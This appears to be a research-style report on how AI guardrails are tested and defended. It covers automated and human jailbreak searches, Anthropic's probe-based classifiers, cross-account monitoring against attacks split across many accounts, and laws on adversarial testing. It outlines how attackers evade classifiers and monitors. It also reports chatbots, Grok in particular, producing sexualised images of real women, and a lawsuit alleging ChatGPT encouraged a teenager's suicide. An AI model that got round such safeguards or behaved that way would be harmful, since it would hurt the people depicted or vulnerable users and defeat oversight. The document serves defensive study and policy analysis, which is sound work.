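| Timing | Week of 13 July, after release | Rounds before release, with fixes in response |

The verdicts don't conflict, because they overlap in only one domain, where FAR.AI used fixed attacks on chat requests while AISI adapted its attacks using inside information. OpenAI had also already worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported before FAR.AI started testing. OpenAI says that AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks, so FAR.AI's result doesn't show that the problem is solved. AISI's "hours" aren't an estimate of how long a criminal would need, because a criminal couldn't read the safety monitor's reasoning.

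The same thing had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues used the same 1,500 attacks on it and found no universal jailbreaks, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided.

OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100 AI chip. The company tested the best jailbreak it found on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With all the safeguards running, the jailbroken model solved 10% of the tasks, and 0% after further fixes. With blocking turned off, it solved 83%, almost the same as the model without a jailbreak. The jailbreak therefore did little damage to the model's abilities, and blocking provided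 nearly all of the protection against it.

The 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI had already studied and fixed, so it is a static result even though an adaptive search produced the attack. The 10% is more informative because it suggests that an enormous search by the company that built the defences found only a partly effective jailbreak. AISI found effective ones in hours, which is nearly the opposite of the argument that search will break defences that people can't.

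OpenAI doesn't say whether AISI's team wrote these jailbreaks by hand or used programs to find them, and AISI has developed automated attacks before. The four private companies that tested GPT-5.6 before its release combined human and automated methods. Experience and what OpenAI let them see were probably these testers' main advantages over FAR.AI's random search.

### What each kind of pass supports

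Neither people nor automated search is consistently the stronger attacker. Search can break defences that people didn't, but people have also succeeded where search failed, as they did on many of the requests in Scale AI's study and in nine of the 29 scenarios in Nasr and colleagues' comparison. A defence is more likely to fail when attackers adapt to it and can see how it responds, whether they are people or programs. Passing a human test is still weak evidence that a defence will withstand search, because few human tests come close to the number of attempts a program can make. The table sets out what a developer can reasonably claim after a defence passes each kind of test.

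| Test | What a pass supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying known attacks | These attacks no longer work in this wording | New attacks, and old ones that someone has adapted to the defence |
| Random combinations of known techniques | Universal jailbreaks are rare among combinations of this kind | Techniques outside the collection, and attackers who learn from failures |
| A paid contest for people | This many people, with their skills, found nothing in the time allowed and for the prize on offer | Attackers with more time or a larger reward, and programs that make far more attempts |
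| Specialists with inside information | Even well-informed experts need longer than the test lasted | Other domains, later versions of the system and much longer efforts |
| Adaptive search | This program found nothing with this budget and this feedback | Other programs, fresh starts and ideas that only a person would have |
| Search by a program that also supplied the training attacks | The model has learned to resist this attacker | Attackers that work differently |

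## Defending against large numbers of automated attempts

Most guardrails judge each request separately, so an attacker whose request is blocked can change a few words and send it again without the first attempt counting against the second. Even if a classifier stops 95% of attempts, a program that keeps trying has a 99% chance of getting through within 90 independent attempts, by which point a person might have given up.

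UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers depended on hundreds of thousands of attempts. UK AISI describes the attack as difficult to stop within any single interaction, but it triggers many blocks as it searches. UK AISI therefore doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough and also recommends batch-level monitoring. Both companies have added defences against this particular method.

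### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked the question and the answer separately, and attackers learned to disguise harmful content so that neither looked bad by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes how the company replaced them, starting with a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. This classifier more than halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious weaknesses, but cost 50% more to run.

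To cut the cost, Anthropic put a cheap check in front of the expensive one. The cheap check never refuses anything itself, so it can be oversensitive without annoying customers. The final version works like this:

1. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer, a "linear probe" multiplies the model's activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the results. This gives a running score for how harmful the exchange looks. The probe averages the score over recent words, so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it.
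2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. About 94.5% of traffic gets no further check.
3. The other 5.5% goes to a stronger classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It reads both sides of the exchange.
4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high. It refused about 0.05% of all traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the second stage.

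The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model already computes. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Anthropic says the whole system adds about 1% to computation, down from 23.7% for the first version.

The table compares the four designs Anthropic tested. A serious break is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

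| Design | Computing cost compared with the older design | Share of traffic refused | Serious breaks | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with a probe (final design) | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

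The final design clearly uses much less compute, but its gain in robustness is less certain. If it were no better than the older design, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. If it were only as good as the two-stage design without a probe, that chance would be 48%. The comparison is also rough because Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions partway through.

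Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that the company reported for its first system in 2025. But the drop is only about a third in the table, where Anthropic measured the older design again. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, but nearly all traffic is harmless, so it is probably close to the false positive rate.

The 1,700 hours of red-teaming on the final design produced no universal jailbreak, and the paid testers also found none in the two-stage design without a probe. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage design, using automated tools and substantial effort. A developer that relied on the bounty alone would have misjudged that design. UK AISI's automated search has since got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers too.

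Even a classifier that attackers can beat may reduce what they gain. Two attacks on the older design cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other, because the disguises also confused the model. AISI's method reduced accuracy much less, so developers can't rely on this protection.

### Ten million requests

A developer could make its classifier stricter, but because harmful requests are so rare, the classifier would wrongly block many harmless requests for each harmful one it caught. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others would correctly block 95 requests and wrongly block about 5,000, so fewer than 2% of the blocked requests would be harmful.

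The next table shows what might happen if the developer moved the threshold. The detection and false positive rates are invented, but any classifier has a tradeoff between the two.

| Setting | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 80% | 0.005% | 80 | 500 | 20 |
| Original | 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 5 |
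| Tighter | 99% | 0.5% | 99 | 50,000 | 1 |

Tightening the threshold catches four more harmful requests but wrongly blocks another 45,000 harmless ones, or more than 11,000 for each additional harmful request caught. That might be worthwhile if the four requests were about nerve agents, but few developers would accept it to stop four phishing emails. A tighter threshold also helps less against an automated search than the table suggests, because the search looks for inputs the classifier still misses.

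### Bans, identity checks and rate limits

When most blocks are mistakes, a single block is poor evidence that a customer means harm, but repeated blocks are much better evidence. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, an ordinary user who sends 1,000 requests in a month will be blocked 0.5 times on average, and has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of being blocked five or more times if the mistakes are independent. A search program that sends 1,000 requests and has 95% of them blocked will be blocked 950 times.

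But a classifier's mistakes are correlated, so a virologist who asks about dangerous pathogens every day might get five blocks in a week. Automatic bans would therefore disproportionately affect people whose legitimate work is closest to the forbidden subjects. The developer can have staff review each case, or exempt customers it has vetted, but then the virologist has to let someone read her conversations or check who she is.

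*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure how much bans slow attackers. The paper's hypothetical developer suspends accounts that make repeated suspicious requests, bans them if they continue, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. Because actual bans would keep interrupting the red-teamers, the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to open a new account. The effect of a ban is then measured in attacker time, like the rest of the test.

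Suppose an automated search triggers 100,000 blocks, and the developer closes each account after 20. The attacker then needs 5,000 accounts. Opening them takes about 830 hours if each takes ten minutes, but 15,000 hours if each takes three hours. Most of the value of a ban therefore comes from how hard it is to open a new account.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that identity checks make it difficult for banned users to keep trying, because they have to pass verification again. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes banks as a model, since they have to verify their customers' identities, for instance with government-issued documents. It also cites US guidance that companies selling synthetic genes should confirm that buyers are legitimate scientists.

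These checks can't stop someone with a stolen identity, a hacked account or a clean record. They also exclude people without the right documents and people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents. The developer also ends up with a collection of identity documents that would attract thieves. Requiring checks only for the riskiest capabilities would limit these problems, though researchers in those fields would still face them.

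Rate limits restrict how many requests an account can send in a given time. At 1,000 requests a day, a search of 700,000 queries would take almost two years on one account, but only a week on 100 accounts. Rate limits therefore depend on other measures that make it hard to get many accounts. They also hinder businesses that legitimately send millions of requests. If the developer exempts those businesses, an attacker who takes over one of their accounts is exempt too.

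These defenses require the developer to keep records. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, an attacker can spread the search over a year so that the developer never has all the attempts on record at once. Longer retention exposes more innocent conversations to leaks, court orders and snooping by staff. The developer could keep only the scores and delete the text, but a reviewer would then have nothing to read when a customer disputes a ban. If a hospital insists on immediate deletion of everything, the developer can't compare the hospital's requests over time.

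### Monitoring across accounts

An attacker with enough accounts can keep the number of blocked attempts on each one low, so the developer has to look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic did this when attackers used its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets. The attackers had split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent, and Anthropic uncovered it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

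Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this as requests arrive. An ordinary monitor first gives each conversation a suspicion score. The system then groups the conversation with earlier ones on similar subjects, from any account. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. This last step is slow but rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

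The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks, each split across several accounts, among a much larger number of harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | Each conversation alone | 75% | 2.7% |
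| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Each conversation alone | 55% | 1.5% |

Looking across accounts helps, but these false positive rates are far too high for a large service. The 1.5% rate is about 30 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's classifiers refuse, though the comparison is loose because one figure counts conversations and the other counts requests. Real attacks are also much rarer than one conversation in 100, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The judge was a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and a stronger one might do better. Brown and colleagues say the method helps with divided attacks but doesn't solve the problem.

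This defense also reduces customers' privacy in an unusual way. The developer has to store their conversations in a form it can compare, and may review one customer's conversation because a stranger asked about something similar.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, are more pessimistic. They consider an attacker who splits a harmful task into permissible requests and sends each from a new identity. They prove that a useful defence against a fixed strategy without retries is possible if harmless requests for the same kinds of help come in persistent, recognisable groups, but impossible if those requests also come from fresh identities that look alike.

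The bookshop's chatbot has the same problem. Four strangers might each ask it one innocent question about a novel's plot, and together the answers might identify the murderer. If hundreds of ordinary readers ask the same questions, the owner can't stop the four without also stopping the readers. Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies, with a limit of 1% on refusals of comparable harmless requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or broke a limit on refusals.

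The two studies differ mainly in what they used as harmless traffic. Brown's team used general coding and web conversations, which are fairly easy to tell apart from pieces of a cyberattack. Sun's team used harmless requests for the same capabilities that the attacker needed. In a real service, how closely harmless requests resemble an attack probably depends on the field, since many people need help reading a log file but few need help with the later stages of making a pathogen.

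Batch-level monitoring should work better against a search for jailbreaks than against a divided task, because a search sets off thousands of blocks, often with very similar inputs, while a divided task may never set off any. Brown and colleagues found some evidence for this when six red-teamers made more than 100,000 attempts against their monitor over two months. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the red-teamers reused variants of the same attack across accounts. However, the red-teamers were people with full knowledge of the monitor, and Brown and colleagues didn't test it against an automated search like AISI's. A program could also vary its inputs deliberately, but it would then benefit less from its earlier attempts.

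### Layers that fail together

If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, together they miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, 25 get through. But if both layers miss the same requests, the second adds nothing and 500 get through. If the second layer misses half of the requests that got past the first, 250 get through.

Layers that work in different ways are less likely to share mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared the scores that different classifiers gave to about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers. But these attacks were fixed, whereas an adaptive search looks for inputs that both layers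 miss, however rare those are in ordinary traffic.

Layers can also fail together because of bugs in the surrounding software. Anthropic found that such bugs could act as jailbreaks, and if a bug skips the classifiers, it doesn't matter whether they would have failed independently.

Layered guardrails can also be harder to beat when a refusal doesn't reveal which layer blocked the attempt. Suppose each of two layers takes 1,000 attempts to get past. An attacker who learns only that the system refused may have to beat both at once, which could take a million attempts. An attacker who can tell which layer was responsible can work on one at a time and may need only about 2,000.

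*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025), a study by FAR.AI and UK AISI, tested this kind of defence by placing input and output classifiers around Qwen3-14B, a small open model. The researchers adjusted each pair of classifiers to refuse 15% of a set of harmless queries. Many publicly available safety classifiers did badly against simple attacks. The best defence was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model given only instructions and a few examples. It did better than ShieldGemma, a specialised safety classifier built from the same model, and reduced the success rate of three standard attacks to 0% on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests.

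An attack designed for layered defences then succeeded on 71% of the same requests. The 0% was therefore another good result against attacks that hadn't adapted to the defence, and the defender had also had the advantage of a 15% refusal rate, which no commercial service could accept. The layers still helped somewhat, since the new attack succeeded less often than a standard attack on the same model without classifiers.

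McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike so that attackers can't tell which layer produced them. They also suggest running every check even after one has flagged the request, because a quick refusal can reveal that it came from an early layer. They advise developers to keep their classifiers private, along with any closely related ones that an attacker could practise on.

Uniform refusals would make it harder for software developers to find out why a legitimate request failed. Running every check on every request would also give up most of the compute saved by a two-stage system, in which 94.5% of traffic never reaches the second stage. An AI developer could run the extra checks only on requests it has already flagged, though an attacker may still learn something from the response times.

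### Patches and continuing search

A developer can patch a working attack once someone reports it. OpenAI says that more than a dozen detailed reports from UK AISI led it to change its products, policy enforcement and classifier training. It also improved its monitoring and measured the result against universal jailbreaks that AISI had found, both by hand and with automated attacks. Those measurements show whether OpenAI fixed the reported problems, but they are weak evidence of how well its guardrails would withstand new attacks.

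Fast patching can still make attacks uneconomic. If a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and works for 100 days, the attacker pays $100 for each day of use, but that rises to $10,000 if the developer finds and patches it within a day. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its models every 24 hours and buys jailbreaks on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice.

Old attacks can start working again after an update, so developers also need to repeat their tests. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang of the security company 1Password recommends automatically running a predefined set of attacks whenever a model or its instructions change. This is sensible and fairly inexpensive to run, but the test is static, so the attacks don't adapt to the guardrails.

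OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a continuing search for new attacks on the current version of the AI agent in its web browser. An attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, looks for prompt injections that work, and OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to resist them. According to ITPro, the company prioritizes attacks that the agent currently fails to resist. This training material changes as the agent improves, unlike a list of past reports. OpenAI said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

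OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and the results are the best evidence so far that the approach works. More than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks succeeded against an older version of GPT-5, but fewer than 23% succeeded against GPT-5.6, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*. The method is expensive, and it creates a dangerous tool, which OpenAI says it keeps separate from the models it releases. Smaller developers may have to rely on patches and attacks published by others.

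GPT-Red also supplied the training material, so the 23% doesn't measure how well GPT-5.6 would resist a search it hadn't been trained on. OpenAI's results on held-out material and old human attacks were encouraging, but some of the held-out attacks still succeeded, and the human attacks were a fixed set. UK AISI attacked GPT-5.6 adaptively with its own methods and succeeded, but it was looking for cyber jailbreaks, whereas OpenAI had used GPT-Red to train the model against prompt injection.

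A more convincing test would run a search program developed outside OpenAI against the model before and after this training, with the same budget each time. If the program's success rate fell about as much as GPT-Red's did, the training would have made the model more robust in general. If it fell only slightly, the training would mostly have taught the model to resist GPT-Red.

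## How reputation and regulation can shape guardrails

Guardrails that resist automated attacks take a lot of computing power and staff time to build, and customers can't see whether they are getting that protection, although they can easily see an offensive image or an embarrassing chat. Critics of AI companies therefore suspect that developers build guardrails mainly to avoid bad publicity.

That suspicion combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that developers respond to outside signals, such as news stories, rankings, lawsuits and regulators' orders. Showing this requires a signal, a guardrail change soon afterwards, and some reason to think the developer wouldn't have made the change anyway. A company's statement that it acted to comply with a law would help.

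If a developer changes its guardrails after a scandal, that isn't enough to show that it favours visible failures over hidden ones, because it may have been working just as hard on weaknesses that nobody had reported. Better evidence would be a comparison of how quickly it fixed equally harmful failures that received different amounts of publicity. The failures have to be equally harmful because a developer that cared only about harm would also fix the most damaging ones first.

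The most serious claim is that developers knowingly present weak guardrails as strong. Supporting it would require evidence of what people at a company knew when they made a public statement, such as an internal test that contradicts the statement or testimony from an employee who saw both the test and the statement. Evidence that a company changed its guardrails under pressure is much easier to find, but it doesn't show dishonesty, because an honest company would also respond to pressure.

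### Rewarded and unrewarded work

An honest developer may still neglect work that earns it nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem for employees with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the tested skills. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

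In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, the employer sees an imperfect signal of the results, and pay rises with that signal. The main version assumes that the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so a higher reward for one task draws effort away from the others. Therefore, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, regardless of measured performance.

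The public doesn't write AI developers a contract, but praise and blame can work much like pay. Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between preventing visible failures, v, and resisting automated search, r. Suppose also that the benefit to the public is

√v + √r

Because of the square roots, each unit of effort on a task achieves less than the one before. The best split is therefore 50/50, since moving effort from the larger share to the smaller one always gains more than it loses.

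Now suppose the developer gets full credit for preventing visible failures but only a fifth of the credit it deserves for resisting search. It will choose the split that maximises

√v + 0.2√r

One more unit of the developer's effort adds about 1/(2√v) to this reward if it goes to visible failures and 0.2/(2√r) if it goes to resistance to search. The reward is highest when these gains are equal, so √r = 0.2√v and r = 0.04v. With 100 units in total, about 96 go to visible failures (v) and about 4 to resistance to search (r).

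The developer's performance on visible failures, √v, is then 39% higher than under the even split, while its resistance to search, √r, is 72% lower. Anyone who checks only for visible failures would rate this product above one with the right balance. The next table shows how the result changes with the amount of credit.

| Credit for resisting search | Units of effort spent on it | Benefit to the public |
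|---|---|---|
| Full | 50 | 14.1 |
| Half | 20 | 13.4 |
| One fifth | 4 | 11.8 |
| None | 0 | 10.0 |

In this example, raising the credit from a fifth to a half recovers about 70% of the lost benefit. A ranking or government test could therefore do a lot of good even if it still undervalued resistance to search.

The numbers are invented, and the example exaggerates the conflict between the two tasks, because a better classifier can stop both a journalist's obvious request and some of a program's attempts. The example also fixes total effort at 100 units, whereas public pressure may increase the total. A developer that would put in only six units without that pressure, split evenly, would devote three to resisting search, which is fewer than under the lopsided split of 100.

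Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that, under their assumptions, an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the first don't distort the second's work. For an AI company, this might mean a separate team for resistance to search, with a budget that managers can't divert whenever a bad news story appears.

### Goodhart's law and safetywashing

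Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law describes a measure that becomes unreliable, whereas in the effort example the measure of visible failures stays accurate and the neglect happens elsewhere.

Static tests of AI guardrails can become less informative once developers know the questions. Suppose a newspaper ranks bookshop chatbots every year, using the same 50 trick questions to try to make them reveal the killers in mystery novels. In the first year, the results are a reasonable guide to how well each chatbot keeps those secrets. By the third year, every owner who reads the newspaper has blocked those 50 questions, and a perfect score is no longer much evidence of how a chatbot would handle a new one.

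A safety score can also mislead when nobody has trained for the test. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models and found that many safety scores were highly correlated with both general ability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore build a larger model and present the resulting rise in its safety score as the product of safety work. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing and want safety measures that researchers can separate from general progress.

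The models in that study are now old, but it is still useful to check whether the score would have improved if the developer had only made the model more capable. Even if it would have, the improvement may be real. A more capable model might recognise a disguised harmful request because it understands text better, and its users would be safer. But the score would be poor evidence that the developer had worked on safety. A correlation also doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead, since a developer could misread its own score in good faith.

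### Grok's image editing

The clearest recent case of a guardrail changing under public pressure involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of Musk's social network X can publicly ask Grok's account for images. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress women and children in real photos or put them in sexual poses. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimates that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women.

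X faced legal and commercial pressure as well as moral pressure. *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the British media regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general were investigating, and that three US senators had called on Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores. X first restricted image editing to paying subscribers, but only in public replies to Grok, so everyone could still use the feature through other routes.

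In mid-January 2026, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, including the UK, where it cited a law against non-consensual deepfakes. Because this block depends on each country's law, the law is clearly part of the reason for it, which makes the case good evidence that developers respond to outside pressure.

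The new limits soon failed in several places. Thubron cites a report by The Verge that people in the UK could still undress images of real women through X's apps and websites, often just by rephrasing the request. Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Malwarebytes, a security company, reports that in these tests Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. In 31 of the 45 successful cases, the reporters had told Grok that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

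The success rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two rounds, but the samples were small. If the true rate hadn't changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. The level of both rates matters more than the fall, because a system that complies with most plain requests has hardly any guardrail to break. The reporters didn't use a search program or disguise what they wanted, and some even volunteered the reason to refuse.

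Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Reuters also found Grok's public account was no longer producing as many sexualised images. X had therefore reduced the public failures, while the chatbot still made similar images in private. This is what one would expect if X cared mainly about visible failures, but a company that cared only about harm might also have started with public posts, because they humiliate their subjects in front of strangers and are easy to copy.

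The speed of later repairs would help to distinguish between these explanations, because X could not plausibly have been unaware of the private failures after Reuters published its results in February. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. That suggests X was slow to remove old images, which is a different failure from generating new ones.

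None of this shows that X knowingly misrepresented its guardrail. Its main promise in January was about the Grok account, where Reuters found an improvement, though many readers probably took the announcement to cover Grok as a whole. Musk also publicly invited people to try to break Grok's image moderation, which would have been strange if he knew how weak it was, although such a challenge is also good publicity. We would need to know what X's own tests had found before the announcement to tell whether X was deceptive or overconfident.

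By October 2026, Grok was refusing at least some requests to undress women. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a Guardian test in which a reporter gave four chatbots an AI-generated image of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did. Google's Gemini refused at first but complied after the reporter reworded the request. Claude can't edit images, and said it wouldn't have made the edit anyway. When asked to remove a woman's dress, ChatGPT and Grok declined, although Grok offered a "less explicit version" that might have replaced the dress with underwear.

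Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) says the chatbots often treated removing a hijab as a simple change of styling, though it can be a serious violation, as ChatGPT acknowledged later in the exchange. Hijab removal hadn't caused the January outcry, so one possible explanation is that developers had fitted their guardrails to that scandal. However, ChatGPT drew the line in roughly the same place as Grok without having caused the outcry, and both companies may simply have followed laws and social norms that focus on nudity. A handful of requests can't show which explanation is right.

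### Protections for teenagers

Companies have also changed their chatbots after being sued. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI announced parental controls a week later and released them at the end of September. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, had faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers since 2024. In October 2025, it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with those characters.

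Given the timing, the lawsuits probably mattered, but OpenAI said it was already working on the protections, so the Raine case may have influenced when it released them more than whether it did. In the first public test, reported within days of the release, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler said he got past the parental controls in minutes.

These protections also need a different kind of test from a guardrail against weapons. The person trying to get round them is usually the teenager they are meant to protect, who is unlikely to be able to run an automated search with a few hundred thousand queries. The main difficulty is working out which users are children. A false positive is an adult treated as a child, and a miss is a child who gets the adult version. A developer could identify children well and still have poor defences against automated attack, or the reverse, so even a real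 improvement in response to a lawsuit is little evidence about the guardrails on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Jailbreak announcements by security companies

Security companies often announce that they have jailbroken a new model. These announcements are also outside signals, because the press may report them and the developer may fix the weakness. The companies benefit when customers worry about AI security. HackerOne's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* lists frequent red-teaming among the methods for meeting the European rules, and promotes HackerOne's own red-teaming work under the same heading.

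A company with something to sell can still be right. The larger problem is that companies rarely publicize failed attempts to break a model. Suppose 20 companies independently test each new model, and each has a 10% chance of finding and announcing something it can call a jailbreak. The chance of at least one announcement is 88%. If a better guardrail halves each company's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one announcement is still 64%. News that someone has broken a model is therefore weak evidence about how that model compares with others.

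An announcement of a successful attack is much more useful if it gives the number of attempts, the share of harmful requests on which the attack worked, and whether the answers gave real help. Readers also have to check whether two reports describe the same test. Malwarebytes' post about Grok, for example, brought the Reuters results to more people but wasn't a second investigation.

The easiest response for a developer that wants good publicity is to block the exact prompt in the announcement. This is worth doing because other people will copy the prompt, but it doesn't fix the underlying weakness.

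### What the law requires of adversarial testing

Regulators could correct the imbalance by specifying what attacks a guardrail has to withstand, including who must carry them out, with what budget, and whether they must include automated search. The main existing rules leave most of these decisions to developers.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model-testing duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities and reach could cause large-scale harm. *Article 55* requires their developers to evaluate the models with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The European Commission's explanatory text, *Recital 114*, allows internal testing or testing by independent outsiders, as appropriate. A developer could apparently meet the wording with a modest human red-teaming exercise, if it could defend that exercise as state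 of the art.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more specific. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to make their safety measures "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, and to test them with state-of-the-art techniques. They must also consider how far people have already got round them and how likely the measures are to become less effective.

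The Code comes closest to defining an attacker where it requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario under study. This standard is sensible because a phishing scenario calls for a different attacker than a biological weapons scenario. But the developer writes the scenario, so it can justify a much weaker test by assuming an unskilled attacker working alone rather than a well-funded group.

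The testing team must be suitably qualified, for example with a relevant PhD or three years of experience in the field, and must have "adequate" time, staff and computing power. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods. UK AISI's specialists took months to develop their automated attack, so a test of 20 business days might find old weaknesses but end before a team could develop a new attack like it.

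The Code doesn't list automated search as a requirement, but it could become one indirectly because what counts as "state of the art" changes as research advances. A regulator could reasonably argue that static tests no longer qualify for frontier models, since adaptive attacks have broken many defences that scored almost perfectly on them. A developer could answer that skilled human testers with inside information are just as good as automated search, and some of UK AISI's results would support this. Companies have some freedom to choose the easier interpretation until the EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules, takes a position.

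Signatories must normally bring in independent testers as well. They can skip this if the new model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they can't find qualified testers after an early search. They also have to tell the AI Office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, what would invalidate that judgement, and how much time and what access the testers had. The Office can ask for random samples of the inputs and outputs. The public may see much less, so regulators could learn more under the Code without a company's reputation changing.

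California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) places the main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and comply with a framework describing how they approach catastrophic risks, including how they use outsiders to check their safeguards. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

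The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so Grok's images would fall outside it. It doesn't specify an attacker, a budget or a testing method. If a developer's framework promises only "rigorous testing", that promise is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to run a million queries of adaptive search. Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks may therefore encourage vague commitments, unless customers or officials start asking for precise ones.

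SB 53 is also directly relevant to the claim of deception, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. If a developer advertised 2,000 hours of failed human attacks while knowing that its own search program had broken the same guardrail in an afternoon, a court could find the advertisement misleading even if every word of it were true. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, so the case would depend on what the developer knew.

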